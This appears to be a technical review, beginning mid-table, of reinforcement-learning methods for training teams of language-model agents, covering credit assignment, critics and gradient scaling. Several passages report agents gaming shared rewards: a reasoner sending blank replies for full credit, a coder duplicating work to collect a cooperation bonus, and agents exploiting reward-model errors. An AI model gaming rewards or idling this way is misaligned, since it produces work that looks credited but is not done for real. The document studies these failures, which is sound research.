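| Untrained pair, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 94.5 | 93.1 | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, two turns with feedback | – | – | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The jump on summaries, from about 23 to 94.5, came mostly from the length and vocabulary measure. The parallel pair's score on it rose from 25.9% to 98.7% with training, while its style score was already 98.3% before training. The agents learned to coordinate in a narrow sense, since each wrote at a length that suited a text it never read. But their prompts only asked for a brief summary and a detailed one, and stating the desired lengths might have worked about as well.

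The single model's low writing scores are also weak evidence about teams, because it had never been trained on this reward. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it with GRPO in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, it reached 91.7% on summaries and 91.0% on introductions, both about two points below the MAGRPO pair. The pair's main remaining advantage was speed. It took about 2 seconds, compared with about 4 for the single model, because its two small models wrote at the same time.

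### What the coders learned

On coding, the fairest comparison is between the trained single model and the pair trained for one turn, because neither got feedback. The pair's test pass rate was 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval and 4 points lower on HumanEval. This is roughly consistent with dividing the work helping only when the problem can be divided. Training improved the pair by 19 and 31 points over the same two agents writing in parallel without training.

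The two-turn results are harder to interpret because the agents had help that none of the baselines had. Between turns, outside tools checked the drafts and reported errors, and in some runs Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model, read the unit tests and suggested edits. In a separate experiment, the agents revised without outside feedback, and their second drafts were about as good as their first. This fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that agents that already have the same information can't add to it by exchanging messages.

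Repeated attempts also removed much of the difference between untrained and trained models. With ten tries at each CoopHumanEval problem, the untrained pair working one after the other solved 87.5% of the problems, the same as the pair trained for two turns. The untrained single model solved 81.3%, and the pair trained for one turn solved 81.2%. So if tests are available to pick out the right program, training mainly reduces the number of attempts needed.

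Liu and colleagues describe four ways the trained coders worked together. The main coder might tidy up the output of the helper's function, `aux`, call `aux` repeatedly on parts of the problem, use it to decide between cases, or write a backup in case it failed. The main coder wrote such a backup for a problem that asks for the larger of two values, or `None` if they are equal, where each value can be a number or a number written as text. `aux` converted the first value to a number but not the second, so it crashed whenever the second was text. The main function then caught the error and did the whole comparison itself.

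The backup handles crashes but not wrong answers. Given two equal numbers, `aux` returns the number instead of `None`, and the main function passes the mistake on. The arrangement also duplicates work, which the reward encouraged by giving the full cooperation bonus to a main function that calls `aux` and then contains a full solution of its own. Liu and colleagues say these schemes emerged under a relatively simple joint reward. The details did emerge in training, but the bonus directly rewarded calling the helper. Without such a bonus, a main coder that can solve the problem alone gains little by calling its partner, and in other teams an agent has stopped contributing altogether.

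### Replacing repeated attempts with a critic

MAGRPO estimates how good a situation is by trying several continuations. For $n$ agents, $K$ joint responses per history and $H$ turns, the branching version needs

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K-1}$$

responses for one problem. Two agents with $K = 4$ write 40 responses over two turns and 680 over four. Cutting $K$ to 2 brings the four-turn figure down to 60, but the estimates become noisier. If all the branches were independent, the variance at the first turn would fall in proportion to $1/K^H$, which is 1/256 for $K = 4$ and 1/16 for $K = 2$. In practice it falls less, because conversations with the same beginning tend to end alike.

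A critic makes the branching unnecessary. It predicts the reward still to come from a given history $h_t$, and each turn's advantage is the change in that prediction plus any reward received on the way:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

Suppose two agents are constructing a building in four turns. With no reward yet and $\gamma = 1$, if the critic predicts 0.4 before the second turn and 0.6 after it, everything the agents wrote in that turn gets +0.2. If they then place a wall badly and the prediction drops to 0.5, the third turn gets −0.1. With an accurate critic, a single attempt of eight responses is enough to distinguish the good turn from the bad one. This matters most when tasks are long and rewards are rare, because the final score alone gives little indication of which turn went wrong.

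Liu and colleagues built two versions. CoLLM-CC has one centralised critic that reads both agents' histories, while CoLLM-DC has a decentralised critic for each agent that reads only that agent's history. The agents need neither kind of critic after training. The centralised critic still gives both agents the same $\delta_t$, so it separates good turns from bad ones but not a good agent from a bad one. A decentralised critic's predictions keep going out of date because it can't see how the other agent is changing. For example, when the main coder learns to write backups, a broken helper function no longer ruins the program, so the helper's critic has to predict a higher score from the same history.

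The group compared the methods on the writing tasks, on CoopHumanEval, and on two Minecraft tasks, in which the agents spelled out words in blocks or built a house while spiders attacked them. The coding and building teams now paired two different models, of three and four billion weights. The building score is the number of blocks common to the built and target structures, as a share of the blocks in either. "Best untrained pair" is the highest score among the three prompted arrangements on each task.

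| Method | Summaries | Introductions | Coding | Words in blocks | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained pair | 22.7 | 57.0 | 62.5 | 18.7 | 46.1 |
| Larger single model, trained with a critic | 94.7 | 95.3 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| MAGRPO | 93.5 | 93.1 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| CoLLM-DC | 95.4 | 94.1 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| CoLLM-CC | 95.2 | 95.0 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on the writing tasks, which last one turn and give partial credit for many things. In coding, CoLLM-DC began to oscillate late in training and finished below an untrained pair. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which can collapse when one wrong token breaks a program. MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC reached almost the same coding score, but MAGRPO took about 5,000 steps to level off, compared with about 2,000 for CoLLM-CC.

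The centralised critic won by a large margin only on spelling words in four turns, where MAGRPO was limited to $K = 2$. On the house task, the pair trained with this critic did slightly better than the other trained pairs but worse than the trained single model, which also survived the spider attacks with full health. The single model did this in one turn, while the pairs had four turns with hints in between.

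These results rest on very few test cases. The coding test had 16 problems, so each is worth about six points, and each Minecraft task had two test structures. Averaging over five training runs reduces the noise from training but can't show how the methods would do on other structures. The decentralised critics failed on coding and on both Minecraft tasks, so their failure is better supported than the size of the centralised critic's lead.

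Critics also increased the memory and time needed for training. In the coding experiment, MAGRPO used 93.8 GB of graphics memory and took 4.5 hours on one H200 chip. CoLLM-CC used 107.4 GB and took 11.1 hours, while CoLLM-DC, which has two critics, used 126.3 GB and took 13.4 hours. The methods generated similar numbers of samples, so CoLLM-CC's faster learning per sample doesn't necessarily mean faster training. If each step corresponds to one sample and steps within a run take equally long, both MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC would have levelled off after roughly two and a half hours. The critic may therefore save little time on a two-turn task, but it has a clearer advantage on a four-turn task because the alternative is generating a tree of hundreds of responses.

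### Training the agents to track what they can't observe

A critic helps evaluate each turn during training, but each agent still has to work out from a long transcript what its partner knows and what remains to be done. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a component for this to MAAC, the centralised-critic method. BCMAAC gives each agent a belief encoder, a recurrent network that carries a summary from one turn to the next. The encoder reads structured facts available to that agent, including messages it has received, and passes the summary to both the agent and the critic.

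The encoder learns partly from the reward and partly from labels. After each attempt, a program uses the full record and the environment's hidden state to label each turn with what was true and what the partner did. The encoder trains to predict both, which gives it a training signal at every turn even when the team's reward arrives only at the end. The agents never have access to the labels.

Chen and colleagues tested BCMAAC on six tasks. In the file task, an explorer can search a file system but not change it, and an editor can change it but not search it. The editor can move a file only if the explorer found its location in an earlier turn and passed it on. The table shows success rates, except for the two search tasks, where it shows how well the final answers matched the correct ones.

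| Task | Test cases | Trained single agent | MAAC | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching across languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Searching across sources | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Reorganising files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

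BCMAAC beat MAAC on all six. MAAC lost to the single agent on files, where a lone agent can search and edit without a handover, and on searches across languages. BCMAAC led the single agent on those searches by 1.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The test sets are again small, and three bridges are too few for very precise results.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the idea of a belief, because BCMAAC gets structured facts and extra labels that MAAC lacks. Chen and colleagues tried versions with only the labels about the task or only those about the partner, and both scored between MAAC and the full method on every task. This suggests that both kinds of label help, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the structured facts, since both versions keep the facts and some labels. The labels also require an environment whose hidden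 state a program can read, which a simulated phone provides and an open-ended office task might not.

### Two agents every time

All three papers define their methods for any number of agents but test them with only two. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that dividing a reward fairly among agents gets harder as teams grow, which would favour a shared reward, but they did not test this with a larger team.

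In the formula for branching attempts that Liu and colleagues derived in 2026, the number of responses grows in proportion to the number of agents. Going from two agents to eight therefore multiplies it by four, while going from two turns to four multiplies it by 17 when $K = 4$. Memory is a bigger obstacle to larger teams. If agents have separate weights, each new agent adds a model, and in CoLLM-DC it also adds a critic. CoLLM-CC has a single critic, but that critic has to read a longer joint history. The formula doesn't cover how many more problems a larger team would have to train on before a shared advantage gave each agent a clear signal.

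Chen and colleagues say they used two agents because they designed the tasks to split into two complementary roles. File commands either read or write, so an explorer and an editor each have an obvious job, but a third agent would not.

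## A planner and a reasoner: when one agent stops contributing

When agents share a reward, an agent that contributed nothing to a win is still rewarded for it. As a result, one agent can stop contributing, as *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-agent team for mathematics. The team consists of a planner (the "meta-thinking agent" in the paper) and a reasoner. The planner decides how to approach a problem, and the reasoner works through the steps and writes the answer.

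In the simpler version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. Each agent has its own weights, and the optimiser freezes one while it updates the other. The reasoner earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 or −1 for a wrong one, depending on the format. The planner earns the average correctness of the solutions written from its plan, so both rewards depend on the same result. A penalty of 1 discourages the planner from giving the answer itself.

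The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Trained single agent | Single agent trained to plan first | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

ReMA came first each time, but by small margins. With Qwen, it solved four more problems than the untrained model on each of two competition sets, one with 30 problems and the other with 40. Its average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly, so its overall average gain came entirely from these two sets.

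In the second version, the agents share weights, learn at the same time, and take turns for up to thirty rounds. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average gain on the seven benchmarks was about 5%. But training was very sensitive to the limits on the number and length of turns. With some settings, the model repeated itself at length or produced empty replies after a few turns.

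The division of labour also broke down in two of Wan and colleagues' side experiments. In one, the planner could break a problem up, rewrite it or pass it on without instructions. When both models had one billion weights, the planner quickly settled on giving no instructions, which avoided penalties for badly formatted output. In the other, the planner's reward depended on how often the reasoner's answers agreed with one another, whether or not they were right. The planner began writing full solutions, and the reasoner began checking them.

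### A blank reply with full credit

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reasoners trained with the multi-turn method often contributed almost nothing. In one example, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner allowed for the two Ls but overlooked the two Es, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner replied with a blank, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner repeated the planner's wrong answer.

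To measure this laziness, they blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the blocked message hardly mattered. In the untrained pair, both agents' messages mattered. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is much better evidence of a fault than the loss of accuracy. Instructions that forbade trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence but didn't close it. The measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since a confident mistake also changes what comes next.

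A small example shows why this can happen with a shared reward. Suppose a planner solves a problem alone in six of eight attempts. The reasoner sends blank replies in four attempts and works properly in the other four, but its replies never affect the outcome. Each group of four has three wins and one loss. The mean reward is 0.75, so GRPO gives every win an advantage of +0.58 and every loss −1.73. In a winning attempt, a blank reply gets the same advantage as the planner's solution. The advantages for the blank replies and for the proper replies each add up to $3 \times 0.58 - 1.73 \approx 0$.

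The shared reward therefore favors neither working nor idling in this case, and even a slight disadvantage to working makes it favor idling. Suppose the reasoner's work introduces an error that turns one of its three wins into a loss. The blank replies now total about +1.03 and the proper ones −1.03. Blank replies are then better for the team, but a reasoner that learns to give them gets no more practice at being useful.

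### Why the training objective favoured short conversations

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to multi-turn GRPO, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the attempt. Suppose the planner has already found the right answer. A blank reply ends the conversation after two turns, while a proper check takes four, and both attempts earn the same reward. Each turn of the short attempt gets half the advantage, and each turn of the long one gets a quarter. They prove more generally that, when rewards are equal, a turn in the shorter attempt gets a larger update unless the longer attempt's update before division is large enough to compensate. In the first twenty training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns.

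They also write that short failures are penalised less than long ones, but their formula implies the opposite, because the larger weight applies to penalties too. The bias therefore favours blank replies only when the team wins anyway. It could still teach the reasoner to send a blank reply whenever the planner's message looks like a finished solution, and in the ELLIPSE example that solution was wrong.

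Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It removes the division by the number of turns.
- It adds a bonus for influence, measured by how much less likely the next message becomes when a given message is deleted. To reduce noise, it averages this over messages with nearly the same meaning in other attempts. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward messages without influence, so this is presumably a slip.)
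- It lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and restart. The restart earns a reward if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Untrained | ReMA | Single agent trained with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
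| 7B | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA did worse than a trained single agent at every size, and Dr. MAMR did better. Dr. MAMR's training was also more stable. With the 7B model, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not.

The gain over ReMA, between five and six and a half points, may be partly due to other differences. At 7B, four of the seven ReMA scores match, to two decimals, the scores Wan and colleagues published for their single-turn version, which trained on a different set of problems. Dr. MAMR also used examples prepared with GPT-4o to learn to restart.

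In ablations on four of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 50.0%, compared with 46.2% for the single agent. Restoring the division by turns lowered the average to 45.0%, and removing the influence bonus lowered it to 43.6%, so the pair needed both changes to beat one agent. When a separate reward model scored every turn, training collapsed within about 30 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the agents exploiting the reward model's errors.

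### Removing an agent

The most direct way to give an agent its own credit is to compare the team's result with the result without that agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, do this for a pair much like ReMA's. Their method, CCPO, has the second agent solve the problem again without the first agent's reasoning. The first agent gets credit of 1 if the pair succeeds and the second agent fails alone, and 0 if both attempts succeed. The second agent can't be assessed this way because only it writes an answer, so its reward combines the pair's result with its own solo result.

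On MATH500, CCPO beat the shared reward with all four models tested under GRPO, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Other results varied widely. On the 40 problems of AMC23, it gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. CCPO also needed extra attempts and checks, and the shared-reward runs did not get the same amount of computing.

Li and colleagues prove that the solo result acts as a baseline for the first agent, so subtracting it can make the gradient less noisy but doesn't change its average. This credit therefore stops rewarding an idle agent for individual wins, but on average it gives the agent no more reason to work than the shared reward does. In the example with eight attempts, a reasoner whose work never affects the outcome would get zero credit whether it worked or sent blanks.

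### Averaging over every order

Removing one agent at a time also assigns credit incorrectly when two agents can replace each other. Suppose a planner and a reasoner each solve 60% of problems alone, and still 60% together because they solve the same ones. A checker solves nothing alone but raises the success rate of either agent, or of both together, to 90%. Removing either the planner or the reasoner from the full team leaves the success rate at 90%, so both get zero credit. The checker gets 0.3, which leaves 0.6 of the team's 0.9 success rate uncredited.

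The Shapley value avoids this by adding the agents in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it joins.

| Order of joining | Planner | Reasoner | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, reasoner, checker | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Planner, checker, reasoner | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reasoner, planner, checker | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reasoner, checker, planner | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Checker, planner, reasoner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
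| Checker, reasoner, planner | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.35** | **0.2** |

The averages add up to the team's 0.9. An agent that only sends blanks adds nothing in any order, so it gets zero. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of an auditing team in which two members report the same finding and a third makes only wrong claims. A shared reward gives all three the same amount, whereas Shapley credit splits the credit for the finding between the two who reported it and penalizes the third for each wrong claim.

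Exact Shapley values require results for every sub-team, so language-model methods approximate them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents the Shapley formula, but its method, SHARP, masks one worker at a time and checks whether the answer changes. This again compares results with and without an agent, and it requires one extra evaluation per worker. The planner gets a share of its workers' average positive credit. On four benchmarks that mostly require searching for information, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best team trained without such credit and 27.9% for a trained single agent. SHARP also rewarded valid tool calls, so the credit alone may not explain its 1.8-point lead over the other team.

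### Following a message's effects

An agent can also earn credit for the later effects of its messages. The bonus in Dr. MAMR counts any change, but a reward can instead credit only improvements. In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), two agents answer a problem, criticise each other's answers and then revise their own. Each agent's reward includes the rise in its partner's score between the first answer and the revision. A critique that makes the partner abandon a correct answer therefore lowers the critic's reward.

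C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), replaces one message with alternatives, reruns the rest of the attempt after each one, and compares how well the team does. COMA makes a similar comparison for game-playing agents, but uses a critic's predictions instead of actual results. C3's reruns are accurate only if the record of the attempt contains everything that affects what follows, including tool results and stored memories.

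C3 and MAGRPO were each used to train a pair of agents, one to write a plan and the other to write the solution. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions to each plan, while MAGRPO made eight separate attempts, each with its own plan and solution. Both methods scored eight solutions, but C3 needed 10 messages instead of 16. Averaged over five training runs, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500 and MAGRPO reached 74.5%. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, both reached 93.4%. These tests limited each response to 512 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 gained an average of 2.3 points over the untrained model, compared with 1.2 for a method that uses a centralised critic.

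C3 becomes harder to use as the team grows. Chen, Sun and colleagues sampled four alternatives to the first agent's message, continued each four times, and checked whether two halves of the continuations ranked the alternatives alike. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Most of the drop occurred because the first message made less difference to the final result. The first agent's job also varied between chains, so team size isn't the only possible cause. A limited budget is also a constraint, because eight attempts spread across five agents' decisions leave fewer than two alternatives per decision, too few to compare.

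### Separate credit or more attempts

All these methods may be unnecessary, because agents may learn the same things from a shared reward if the team makes enough attempts. CCPO's theorem implies that its credit changes the noise in learning but not the average direction. Every rerun also uses computing that could go towards another full attempt. Jha and colleagues, for example, train teams of four without per-agent credit. The ReMA results don't settle whether per-agent credit is needed, because ReMA's objective had a separate bias towards short conversations that more attempts would not remove.

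A fair experiment would start every team from the same model, with the same roles, problems and optimiser, and remove the division by turns from every method. It would set the same limit on total generated tokens for each method, counting reruns, and let the shared-reward team use its tokens on larger groups of attempts. It would repeat the training several times with two, four and eight agents, include a single agent with the same token limit, and plot accuracy against tokens used. If the shared-reward teams caught up as the limit rose, per-agent credit would only save computation. If they levelled off at a lower accuracy, with one agent's messages no longer affecting the result, then agents would be learning something from per-agent credit that they don't learn from the shared reward.

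C3's comparison with MAGRPO comes closest, since the two methods shared a starting model, a workflow and a limit of eight scored solutions. But it covers only pairs of agents, and it did not test whether MAGRPO would catch up if it made more attempts with the tokens that C3 saved.

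## Solver, verifier and searcher: unstable updates when roles differ

Even when every agent does useful work, training can make much larger updates to one than to the others. GRPO measures each attempt against the team's average score, which may be a poor baseline for some agents. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable training to this mismatch and proposes a simple correction.

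One of their teams answers questions using a search engine. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If it doesn't, a search agent writes a query, and the verifier looks at the results. Once the verifier decides there is enough information, an answer agent writes the answer. An easy question might take one search, while a hard one might use up all four permitted turns and still fail. The search agent would then write more text in failed attempts than in successful ones, even if its queries are good.

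Plain GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward over attempts, so each attempt counts once. But the search agent's update averages over the queries it wrote, so an attempt with three queries counts three times. The two averages agree only if the agent writes as many queries, on average, in successful attempts as in failed ones.

### Deriving the scaling factor

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the reward over all attempts at one problem. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ be the same quantities over the texts of agent $k$, with each attempt's reward counted once for every text the agent wrote in it. If $z$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make a text more likely, that text contributes

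$$g = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\,z$$

to the agent's gradient. Its squared length is $\|z\|^2 (R-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$.

To find the average over the agent's texts, first suppose that the length of $z$ has nothing to do with the reward. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, and only the average of $(R-\mu)^2$ remains to be found. Splitting $R-\mu$ into $(R-\mu_k)+(\mu_k-\mu)$ and squaring gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because $\mu_k$ is the mean of $R$ over exactly these texts. The two squares average to $\sigma_k^2$ and $(\mu_k-\mu)^2$, so

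$$\mathbb{E}_k\|g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_k\|z\|^2\cdot\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\Delta_k.$$

The last term, $\Delta_k$, corrects for any link between the length of $z$ and the reward. Feng and colleagues argue that it is usually small, because the reward depends on the final result while $z$ depends mostly on the randomness of individual words. This is plausible but not certain, since failed attempts may contain more improbable words, which tend to produce larger gradients.

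Dr. MAS replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the agent's own $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, which makes the fraction exactly 1.

### A worked example

Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and an agent acts once in each success and seven times in the failure. The team's mean is $\mu = 0.875$ and its variance is $0.875 \times 0.125 \approx 0.109$. The agent wrote 14 texts, half of them in the failed attempt, so $\mu_k = 0.5$ and $\sigma_k^2 = 0.25$. The factor is

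$$\frac{0.25 + (0.5-0.875)^2}{0.109} \approx 3.57.$$

In plain GRPO, each of the agent's texts from a success gets an advantage of +0.38, and each text from the failure gets −2.65. These average −1.13, so the optimiser mostly pushes this agent away from what it wrote. Dr. MAS instead gives advantages of +1 and −1, which average to zero.

If every attempt scores either 1 or 0, the factor simplifies to

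$$\mu_k\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu} + (1-\mu_k)\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, both fractions and the factor equal 1, however unevenly the agent's actions are split between successes and failures, so the mismatch depends on the success rate as well as the roles. The table shows the factor for an agent that acts once in each success and three times in each failure.

| Successes out of eight | $\mu_k$ | Factor |
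|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 2.20 |

The factor is large when an agent does much of its work in attempts with the rarer outcome. An agent that acts mainly in failed attempts gets oversized updates on problems the team usually solves and undersized updates on problems the team usually fails. This can happen even when the team's overall success rate is 50%, because GRPO computes the statistics separately for each problem.

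An agent that acts exactly once in every attempt has $\mu_k = \mu$ and $\sigma_k = \sigma$, so Dr. MAS changes nothing for it. MAGRPO's two coders each act once per attempt when they train for a single turn.

The correction also does not improve credit assignment, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the baseline mainly affects noise, and changing the standard deviation rescales the update. Neither change shows whether a particular query helped. If a team calls an agent only in failed attempts, all of that agent's advantages become zero and it learns nothing from the problem. That may be reasonable when another agent decides whom to call, but a bad query in those attempts is not penalized.

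### Results in mathematics and search

Feng and colleagues tested a pair of agents on mathematics and the three-agent team on search. In the mathematics pair, a solver proposed a solution and a verifier approved or rejected it, for at most two rounds. The pair used Qwen3 models with four or eight billion weights and made eight attempts at each problem. The search team used Qwen2.5 models with three or seven billion weights and made five attempts at each problem.

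The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per question, a measure called avg@16, and then over six mathematics or seven search benchmarks.

| Task and model | Weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | Shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4B | Separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | Shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
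| Mathematics, 8B | Separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | Shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3B | Separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | Shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7B | Separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for search are relative, and correspond to 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. About three quarters of the search gain comes from the last row, where plain GRPO failed. Without that row, the gain is 1.8 points, or 4.8%. With shared 7B weights, the gain was one point, and the corrected team beat the single agent by only 0.4 points.

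Dr. MAS still scored higher in all eight settings, which is better evidence for it than the size of the average gain. The results don't consistently support the paper's suggestion that separate weights make the correction more important. In mathematics, the 4B model gained more with separate weights, but the 8B model gained more with shared ones. Much of the 8B gain came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, where accuracy rose by 12.1 points with shared weights and 1.7 with separate weights.

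Feng and colleagues trained three separate 3B models in about 13 hours, compared with 12 hours for one shared model on the same four GPUs. They moved each model off the GPUs whenever it was idle, so memory is less of an obstacle to separate weights than it would be if every model had to stay loaded.

### The team that stopped searching

In the failed 7B run, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became NaN ("not a number"). The team learned not to call the search agent, which Feng and colleagues blame on the high gradient norms. Probably the damaged search agent wrote useless queries, so the verifier did better by skipping it. With Dr. MAS, all three agents' gradient norms stayed low, and the team kept searching.

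The researchers trained versions that used only half of the correction:

| Baseline | Divisor | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Team mean | Team standard deviation | 28.0 |
| Agent's mean | Team standard deviation | 39.1 |
| Team mean | Agent's standard deviation | 42.9 |
| Agent's mean | Agent's standard deviation | 43.8 |

The worked example gives the same ranking. Its factor of 3.57 falls to 2.29 if only the mean changes and to 1.56 if only the standard deviation does. But dividing by a larger standard deviation also makes the updates smaller, and none of the four versions was plain GRPO with a lower learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit requires statistics for each agent and how much comes from smaller steps.

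The formula can't account for the whole spike either. In a group of $G$ attempts, no squared advantage can exceed $G-1$, so with five attempts the factor is at most 4. A factor of 4 would only double the typical length of an agent's gradient contribution, far too little to explain a norm of 80. Perhaps the first oversized updates moved the weights to a place where the model's texts had larger gradients, which made the next updates larger still.

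The answer agent's gradients raise a similar doubt. This agent normally acts once, at the end of an attempt, so its factor should be close to 1, yet its gradient norm also spiked early in training in the 3B search team. Damage to one agent may spread to the others through the text they read. Dr. MAS clearly made these runs more stable, but the evidence that it did so entirely by removing this factor is weaker.

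### Comparing texts that answer the same prompt

Dr. MAS still pools texts that an agent wrote in different situations. An agent's first and fourth queries respond to different contexts, and the fourth may come from an attempt that was already going badly. AT-GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues used to train their coder and tester, avoids this by comparing only the four candidates that an agent writes from one context.

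Because the team continues only from the best candidate, two agents write $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ texts over four turns, compared with 680 in the version of MAGRPO that continues from every joint response. Each group contains texts from only one agent at one turn, so the factor that Feng and colleagues derived is always 1.

Zhao and colleagues prove that always continuing from the best candidate is the right choice if a higher immediate score never means a lower chance of eventual success. That condition can fail in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, because pushing one box into place can block the route for another. A second drawback is that the agents train on the best of four drafts, but in use they have to continue from the only draft they wrote.

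### Mixing the team's reward with an agent's own

AT-GRPO adds a local reward for each agent's own part of the job:

$$r_i = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in all their experiments and did not tune it. In the mathematics team, one agent reasons in words and another writes a program to compute the answer. The team earns 1 if its final answer is correct. The reasoner's local reward is 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for the right format. A reasoner whose answer is correct and well formatted earns $0 + 1 = 1$ if the team is wrong. If its answer is wrong but well formatted and the team is right, it earns $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$. The local reward reduces undeserved credit, but with these weights an agent can still earn more from a teammate's success than from its own.

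In the planning tasks, the local rewards nearly gave away the solution. On Plan-Path, where the agents must find a route across a grid, 80% of the planner's local reward depended on whether its move lay on a shortest path. To test how much this mattered, Zhao and colleagues retrained the 8B team with a team reward only for success and a local reward only for valid formatting. Accuracy fell from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path and from 96% to 93% on Sokoban, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. The more detailed rewards helped a little, but the agents could learn these tasks without them.

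### How much of the planning gain came from AT-GRPO

The paper's best-known result is that planning accuracy rose from 14–47% with a trained single agent to 96.0–99.5% with a team. The table gives the intermediate results for the 8B model.

| Method | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 48 | 9 | 12 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 54 | 14 | 47 |
| Team, untrained | 72 | 16 | 71 |
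| Team, plain GRPO | 99 | 30 | 96 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 99.5 | 96 | 93 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 99 | 98 | 96 |

The 14–47% range leaves out Sudoku, where the trained single agent scored 54%. More importantly, plain GRPO already brought the team to 99% on Sudoku and 96% on Plan-Path. Only Sokoban needed AT-GRPO, which raised accuracy from 30% to 96% or more. A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights reached only 10–11.5% on Sokoban, even with AT-GRPO.

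The team also differed from the single agent in more than size. In the team, one agent wrote programs and a planner turned their output into moves, while the single agent chose moves without a partner to write programs. The programming agent learned to write standard search algorithms, which solve such puzzles reliably, so part of the team's lead probably comes from having a program do the searching.

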